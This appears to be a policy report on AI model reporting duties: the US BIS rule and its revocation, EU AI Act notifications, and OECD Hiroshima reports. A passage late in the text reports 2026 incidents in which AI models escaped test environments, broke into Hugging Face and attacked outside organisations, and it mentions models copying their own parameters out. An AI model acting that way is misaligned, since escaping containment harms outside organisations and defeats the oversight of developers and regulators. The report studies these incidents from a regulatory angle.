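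Both supporters and industry critics of the rule worried about the security of sending such sensitive material by email. SIIA and CCIA wanted a safer method of submission, while METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended end-to-end encryption of the emails. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, considered the reports valuable and the rule suitably limited. It also found a drafting flaw in BIS's reference to measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests, because a higher score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may mean the model is more dangerous.

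METR wanted the rule to name the dangerous abilities listed in the order and suggested tests such as Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Common tests would have made companies' answers easier to compare. But SIIA warned that benchmarks were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. An international registry that recorded test results would face the same problems.

Others wanted BIS to collect more information. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a registry of large groups of advanced chips, to which data centres and chip-makers would report. Officials could have compared those reports with what developers told them. Chaudhry also asked for notice within a week when a model showed unforeseen dangerous abilities, and for a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS.

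In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) joined other critics of compute thresholds in asking BIS to base the reporting trigger on performance instead. But a performance threshold cannot trigger a notice six months before training begins. Omaar also raised concerns about open-source projects, where contributors in several countries may work informally and nobody clearly owns the weights. A requirement to report who owns and possesses a model is hard to apply to such projects.

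Few of these comments discussed sharing information outside BIS. METR asked for guidelines on what the bureau could share inside and outside the government. IAPS suggested that BIS might become a clearing house, sorting reports on safety and security before passing them to other bodies. SIIA wanted the questions to fit the EU's code of practice and the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, mainly so that companies would not have to report similar information repeatedly. BIS had proposed none of this and planned to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

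### Did the Act reach this far?

Republican politicians had attacked the duty's legal basis from the start. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent. She complained that he had used it for AI reporting but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production (Axios, *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI*, 2023).

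In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the executive order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the letter at a hearing the next month, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The Utah Attorney General, who signed the letter, argued that the Act lets a President order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology.

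Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired that hearing, called the use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the country was not at war and that, if AI was an emergency, it had no end in sight. She also repeated a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government's records would give foreign spies and hackers a list of targets. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat present, defended the order as balancing innovation with equity and potential with pragmatism. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, later asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, arguing that it misused emergency powers and would make developers report indefinitely.

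Bullock thought these were reasonable policy objections but weak legal ones. Section 705 gives the President a separate power to collect information, so the order could be lawful even if it did not command production. Nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single round. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes other than military production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock quoted James Baker, a former federal judge, who had written in 2021 that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong".

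Earlier surveys had described an industry at one point in time, but BIS wanted continuing reports whose content it could change. Section 705 requires the information to serve the administration of the Act. A question about how many companies can build a model for the armed forces is easy to link to that purpose, but BIS needed several steps of argument to justify asking whether a chatbot can copy itself. No court had to decide whether that argument was sufficient.

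The leading developers had the strongest standing to sue, but none seemed inclined to. Bullock found no fundamental objection to mandatory reporting in their comments, and the companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. OpenAI did ask BIS to collect standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

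In October 2024 Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended rule soon and thought reporting was "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. Bullock also hoped Congress would one day explicitly authorise such a system. Congress had not done so by 20 January 2025. On that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a new executive order rescinded the October 2023 order.

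## The revocation of January 2025 and what survived it

President Trump ended the US reporting duty on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order he signed, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, including the AI order, which was 59th on the list. The revocation immediately removed the instruction to collect information from AI developers but did not change the law under which Biden had given it.

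### The reasons given

Trump gave no reason specific to AI for the revocation on 20 January. In the opening section of his order, he blamed the previous administration for "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", then turned to diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. He directed the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

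Three days later, Trump signed a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), that dealt only with AI. He described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

Neither order mentions the reporting duty, the compute threshold or the Defense Production Act. Biden's order had also covered subjects such as civil rights, workers and immigration, so the stated reasons do not show whether the new administration objected to the reporting duty in particular. Trump also did not adopt the critics' argument that the Act did not authorize it.

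The second order set up a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security were to immediately identify any action that might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind that action, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If this took time, officials were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The administration released the plan in July 2025, and it opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

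### What fell and what remained

The proposed reporting rule, as reproduced by AGORA, cites as its legal authority the Defense Production Act, the 2012 executive order that delegated the Act's powers to the Commerce Department, and Biden's AI order. Trump revoked only the AI order, leaving the other two in place. Both January 2025 orders also state that they do not impair the authority the law gives any department or agency.

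Section 705 of the Act was therefore unchanged, and the Commerce Department could still use it to demand information from industry. The revocation removed the department's orders to use that power on AI developers, along with the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the temporary thresholds.

In principle, a later president could restore the duty almost as quickly as Trump removed it. BIS sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed his order, and it could now start from its old questionnaire and draft rule.

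However, section 705, like most of the Defense Production Act, expires unless Congress renews it. In 2018 Congress extended the section to 30 September 2025, so any later demand for information depends on a further extension. A registry that relied on reports under the Act would need the president to want the reports and Congress to keep renewing the power to require them.

The cloud proposal relied on an emergency that President Obama declared in a 2015 order, and that emergency also outlasted Biden's AI order. Because Biden's order had amended the 2015 order, Trump reported the revocation to Congress under the laws on emergency powers. In a letter of 17 March 2025, he confirmed that the emergency remained in effect.

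### The unfinished rule and the survey answers

Because BIS had not adopted the quarterly reporting rule, no company ever had to send a notice under it. BIS's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, a public list of rules in preparation, still placed the proposal in the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), which appeared in September, more than seven months after the revocation. The listing indicates that BIS had not formally withdrawn the proposal when it compiled the agenda. It is poor evidence that BIS still meant to adopt the rule, since the order of 23 January suggested the opposite.

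Later evidence is thinner. In 2026 AGORA still labeled the rule as proposed, but it relied on a copy from November 2024. FR Tracker, an automated index of Federal Register documents, showed no matching final rule in February 2026. BIS probably let the proposal lapse without announcing its end. This made little difference to companies, but it could have misled a foreign government whose officials consulted the agenda in September 2025 and found a US reporting system apparently one step from completion.

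BIS also held the answers to its compulsory survey of January 2024. Neither of Trump's orders directed the bureau to delete them, publish them or pass them to anyone else. The Defense Production Act has its own confidentiality provisions, so legal protection for the companies' answers did not depend on the revoked order.

The answers would be of limited use to a registry today. They described companies' activities and plans in early 2024, when few, if any, finished models exceeded 10^26 operations. BIS had no system for updating the answers.

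### The export rule on model weights

Another federal measure with a threshold of 10^26 operations took much longer to disappear. In the last week of Biden's term, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

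The rule's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The revocation of the AI order therefore did not affect the rule. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

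Licence applications would have given BIS a different kind of record from the reporting duty. When a company applied to send a covered model abroad, officials would have learned who held it and where the copy was going. A developer that trained a model in the United States and kept the weights there would not have needed a licence, however large the training run. An international registry could have used the information in the applications to connect a model trained in one country with a copy running in another.

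On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also objected that the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them "to second-tier status", in a passage quoted by Kharon, which sells information on trade restrictions.

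The rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have submitted its decision to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses before the rule can take effect, and Congress has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

The department told GAO that the press release was only a first step towards rescinding the rule and informed the public how officials would use their discretion. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review. But it found that a blanket refusal to enforce the rule against anyone was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted.

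GAO compared the case with one it had decided that January, in which the federal regulator of credit unions had used a press statement to stop requiring certain credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had found that ending the requirement changed the credit unions' obligations, so that statement was also a rule. By the same reasoning, if BIS had completed its reporting rule for AI developers, it could not properly have cancelled the requirement by press release. It would have had to notify Congress first.

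That protection would have been weak in practice. GAO's decision did not make BIS enforce the export rule, and BIS had not sent the press release to Congress when the law firm Pillsbury wrote about the decision. Although officials had publicly disowned the rule, the firm advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case.

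BIS had already tried to resolve this with a final rule, which it sent for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release, as part of a new rule on chips. In the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the bureau confirmed that it had never enforced the old one.

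Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that the new rule removed the control on model weights but kept a few of the older rule's chip provisions. The new rule also restricts chip exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Federal officials may therefore learn more about who is buying computing power, but these checks do not require developers to report which models they are training.

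### How little it took

A foreign government that had built a registry on the American reports would have lost its source on 20 January 2025. Trump could revoke Biden's order without a vote in Congress, a public consultation or a court ruling. Neither of his own orders provided for notice to other governments, and his letter to Congress came eight weeks after the revocation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had given political warning by promising the repeal, but foreign governments had no legal right to advance notice or to a final set of reports before the duty ended.

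The loss is hypothetical, because BIS had not proposed to share the reports abroad. If a registry had been operating, its staff could have kept the existing entries, but without the quarterly confirmations they could not have known which were still current.

This is a reason not to rely on an executive order, but it applies less strongly to other forms of national law. Congress would have to vote to repeal a statutory duty. A regulation falls in between. An agency must normally go through a formal process to remove one, as BIS eventually did with the export rule, but it can stop enforcing the regulation long before then. For 18 months a foreign official could have read the control on weights in the American code and learned nothing useful from it. Anyone choosing national filings to feed a registry would have to check whether the duty is still law and whether an authority is collecting the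 filings.

### The threshold in state law

The threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the duty it was written for. CSIS finds that American state bills often use a high compute threshold inspired by Biden's order. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, California enacted SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models that December, and Illinois has since approved another.

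This survival would help a registry. When several laws use the same threshold, a developer can determine with one calculation whether its model falls under all of them, provided the laws count operations in the same way. A president also cannot revoke a state law by signing an order.

But the states mostly borrowed Biden's test for which models to cover and attached different duties. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine share four obligations: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce those risks. Advance notice of a training run, the core of the BIS rule, is not one of the four.

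The state laws also face federal opposition. In 2025, Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House later asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern about cyberattacks, Trump signed an order on government access to models before release, but made participation voluntary. The administration still cannot remove the thresholds that states have already enacted unless it wins in court or persuades Congress to act.

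## EU notification of models with systemic risk, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's notification duty comes from the AI Act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council (the body of member states' governments) adopted in June 2024. Only another law can repeal it, so no single official can end the duty as President Trump ended the American one. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable models, whom it calls providers, to notify the European Commission of those models. The Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so only since 2 August 2026.

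### Which models the duty covers

The duty to notify applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, it has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

A developer might train a model that matches the best ones using only 8 × 10^24 operations. The model would meet the definition in Article 51, but the developer would not have to notify anyone. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only compute can trigger a notice until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. The AI Office would have to find such a model itself.

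According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider in its own right only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the changes would have to take more than 2 × 10^25. Two companies could then send notices about models that share one pre-training run, and a registry would need to link those notices.

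A company that places its model on the EU market has the same duties whether it is American, Chinese or French, except that a company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before release. The AI Office can therefore collect notices from most of the world's leading developers, whereas the proposed American rule covered only American companies and people in the United States.

### When the two weeks begin

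The two-week notification period begins when a model meets the threshold or when its provider knows that it will. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to send the notice. The Commission expects a notice once a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold.

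A provider whose estimate is below the threshold of 10^25 operations must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as it develops the model. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and later decides to add 3 × 10^24. The new total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the two-week notification period begins when the company makes that decision, even if the extra training is months away.

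This timing suits a registry better than the quarterly reports proposed in the United States. A company that decided on 16 April to start a large run would have to send its notice by 30 April, rather than 15 July under the BIS proposal.

The Commission treats any changes a provider makes to a model after the large pre-training run as further development of the same model, so fine-tuned versions and later updates do not need their own notices. One notice therefore corresponds roughly to one large training run, which is the unit a registry needs. However, a provider may sell several products from the same run, so officials would need a list of product names to match products on the market to notices.

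The AI Office's records may temporarily omit older models. Providers that were already training or planning a covered model on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission, but those that had placed a model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Llama 3.1-405B, which exceeds the threshold and which Meta released in July 2024, could therefore be missing from the records until the summer of 2027. So could most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025.

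### What a notice contains

Article 52 requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission specifically asks the provider to give its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and to describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. The guidelines also set out which operations to count.

This is a small amount of information, but the American proposal did not guarantee even a compute figure.

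| Field in the minimum record | In the Article 52 notice | Where else the AI Office could look |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The provider sending the notice | Details of its EU representative |
| Which model | No common identifier specified | The provider's report on the model |
| How much compute | A figure in FLOP and the method | Technical documentation |
| When | No dates specified | Technical documentation on the training process |
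| Where | Not specified | A request for information |

The AI Office has practical guidance for providers on how to notify, and may use it to ask for more information. It can also demand the technical documentation that every covered provider must keep, which describes the model's training process, computing resources and energy consumption. The office could therefore assemble most of a registry entry, but it would have to request some of the facts separately for each model.

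Providers must submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it for incident reports, requests to reassess a model and the reports that the code of practice requires. Companies had objected to BIS's plan to collect sensitive answers by email, a problem that EU SEND largely avoids. Using one platform also brings all the filings about a model to the same office.

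### Disputing the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It has to prove this, normally by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture and the number of parameters and training examples.

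The Commission compares the model with the best models at the time of the notice and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. As the leading models improve each year, a provider can more easily argue that a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations does not pose systemic risk, so the procedure partly compensates for the threshold becoming outdated. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk and expects the provider to keep managing it.

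The provider must follow the rules for systemic-risk models while it waits for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

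If a provider's argument against classification were accepted, its model would no longer be classified as having systemic risk, even though the training run took place and the AI Office still had the notice. A registry that copied the EU's list of systemic-risk models would then lose the entry, while a registry of large training runs should keep it.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". These powers could cover very capable models that fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations, provided that the Commission or the panel learns of them.

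If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider. The duties then apply from when the model crossed the threshold. For a model designated under Annex XIII, they apply only once the Commission informs the provider. That provider can request a reassessment six months after the decision, but must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

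The panel was supposed to matter most during the first year, when the Commission could not yet investigate or fine anyone. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts that year. But the Commission did not announce the appointment of the 60 experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

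### What signatories of the code of practice send

A provider's dealings with the AI Office start with notification. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they meet these requirements. Its signatories send the AI Office two main documents.

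One document is the safety framework already described. The other is a model report, which explains how the company assessed and limited the risks of a particular model. Under the code, the company gives the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

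A notice and a model report therefore describe the same model at different stages. The notice may arrive before training starts, perhaps a year before the product exists, and the model report shows that the company finished and released it. If no matching report has followed long after a notice, the company may have abandoned the run, delayed the release or kept the model for internal use. Officials would have to ask the company which of these happened, because the Act does not require quarterly confirmations like those in the American proposal.

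Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here, and Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign must still notify their models and tell the AI Office how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They can expect more requests for information, and their reports will be harder to put into a common format.

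The AI Office has gone further towards standardising incident reports, publishing a template for them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under the Commission's guidelines, reportable incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

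### The missing list

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date. The Commission may leave out trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission's consolidated text sets no deadline for the first list and does not specify what it should contain beyond the models.

As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty began, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced how many notifications it has received. A foreign government therefore cannot use the EU system even to find out which models are in the class.

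The AI Office evidently has a working idea of which companies belong on the list. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their special duties. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, but the Commission did not publish all their names.

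The number of notices is difficult to estimate from outside the AI Office. The median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 is a worldwide count. It includes older models that providers do not yet have to notify and models that companies do not offer in Europe. But the AI Office should also have notices about runs that have not yet produced a finished model. The number of notices could therefore be well below 77 or, less probably, above it.

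When the list appears, anyone will be able to copy the models' names into an international registry. The list may not include the compute figures, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to the notices.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, gain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, so the penalty for hiding a model could far exceed the cost of sending a notice.

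A fine deters only if the AI Office finds out about the undeclared model. The Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Employees who know of an undeclared training run are probably the most useful source, since customers would usually learn of a model only after its release.

The AI Office is short of staff. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged active enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If it does, the records on those companies should become fairly reliable, but smaller providers whose models were trained with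 just over 10^25 operations may receive little attention.

### The escaped models and the research exemption

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the Act covers a model before its release. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as one of its members, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

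Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

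Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If it proceeds, the companies are likely to dispute whether the Act applied to the tests.

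#### The case that the Act does not apply

Zhang bases this argument on three definitions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that a model still in the laboratory has no provider, so nobody has to assess its risks or report incidents involving it. Zhang thinks the drafters had a finished product in mind and left a structural gap for models in training.

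The companies can also cite Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

#### The case that it does

Article 2(8) also states that its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models attacked real organisations, so the Commission has some basis for arguing that the exclusion does not apply. But the companies had meant to test them in closed environments, and an accidental escape probably does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

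The Commission has a stronger argument in its own guidelines, where it says that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and that it expects providers to manage systemic risks from then on. On this view, a company that intends to sell a model has to manage those risks before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

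The notification duty supports the Commission's position. Article 52 requires a notice as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, which is usually before training. If the Act did not apply to any model until its release, that requirement would have almost no effect. The drafters must have intended at least some duties to begin earlier.

This argument works well for a model that a company plans to sell, but poorly for one that it plans to use only internally. The Commission's guidance refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The Commission interprets that phrase broadly, to include models used only internally if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. This would probably cover a model that a company runs internally to answer customers' questions, but it might not cover one that a laboratory uses only to help design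 its next model.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until it does, a registry that relied on EU notices might not learn about models that companies do not release. A company might also say that it had not yet decided whether to release a model, and officials would struggle to disprove this before training began. The 2023 US executive order avoided this problem because it applied to training regardless of what the company planned to do with the model.

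### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act while these duties were taking effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 meant to simplify the Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's largest change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

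The Omnibus did not change Article 52. The Commission's consolidated text marks passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and it marks none in that article. Article 51 also seems to remain in force, since the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU rolled back no rules already in force, which included the duties on general-purpose models.

The EU's process was slower and more predictable than the American revocation. Parliament and the Council negotiated in public view for months, and companies could read the final text before it applied. But the episode shows that governments will reopen a new law under pressure from industry. They could have weakened notification in the same package.

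### Changing the threshold by delegated act

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51 lets it adopt a delegated act, a measure by which the Commission amends certain details of a law on behalf of Parliament and the Council. It must do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example after training methods or chips improve. It can also add benchmarks, which could trigger notices for capable models that needed little compute.

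Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts an act changing the threshold, then sends the act to Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The threshold could therefore change within half a year of the Commission's decision, and foreign officials would have at least a few weeks' warning, and usually several months'.

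The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 led EU policymakers to consider updating the systemic-risk threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to handle the question separately from the Omnibus.

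*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the European Commission still had not committed itself on the threshold in April 2026, when tens of models looked likely to cross it within months. The Commission's online guide for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

Raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 would match the figure in California's law and make the two sets of records easier to combine. But a registry would then not receive notices for the roughly fifty models forecast to fall between the current threshold and the new one at the end of 2026.

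The loss would occur because the Act uses the same threshold for notification as for heavier duties. Most of the burden that France and Germany want to reduce comes from risk assessment, testing and security, while a notice requires little more than a number and an explanation. The Commission cannot raise the threshold for the heavier duties and keep it at 10^25 for notification. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create two thresholds.

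## The OECD's Hiroshima Process reports, 2025 to 2026

Companies already complete one international form about advanced AI for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD publishes the answers in full, and had published 60 of these reports by the end of November 2026, including several from leading American developers. The reports are voluntary and describe how an organisation manages risk, but they do not list the models it has trained or plans to train.

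### From a code of conduct to a form

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. In March 2024 the ministers promised to develop a way to monitor whether companies applied the code, and the OECD wrote a questionnaire, tested it that summer and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

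The launch came less than three weeks after President Trump ended the American reporting duty. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 filed reports that year, 12 of them by the end of April.

### The original questionnaire

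The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks and tests its systems |
| Risk management and security | 8 | How it deals with weaknesses and protects data and model weights |
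| Transparency | 5 | What it publishes about its systems and training data |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Staff training, internal policies and the handling of incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content |
| Safety research | 4 | Research and investment to reduce risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Education and socially useful projects |

None of the 39 questions requires the name of a model, the compute used to train it, or the dates of its training or release. The closest question is in the transparency section, where the OECD asks whether an organisation publishes technical documentation, how often it updates it, and how the documentation reflects "new significant releases". An organisation can answer by describing its publication policy, without listing any releases.

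The questions about incidents also concern procedure. The OECD asks whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, keeps records of its response and shares information with others. A developer whose model had escaped from a test environment could answer all these questions truthfully without mentioning the escape.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little a completed form may contain. In 36 of its 39 answers, the company referred readers to its own website, usually to a named section of its "Transparency Hub". It mentioned one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when referring readers to that model's system card, a public document about the model's abilities and safety tests. It gave no compute figure or training date. Someone compiling a registry would have to read the linked documents, which the company can change after filing.

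### Who has filed

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026. The table shows when it published reports from some of the best-known model developers.

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | October |
| Google | April | October, apparently |
| Microsoft | April | October |
| OpenAI | April | October |
| Amazon | October | None |
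| Cohere | None | October |
| Meta | None | None |
| Mistral AI | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

Meta and Mistral were among the 17 organisations that helped develop the form. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of those organisations had completed it by late 2025. Mistral pledged in May 2026 to file a report but had not done so by the end of November.

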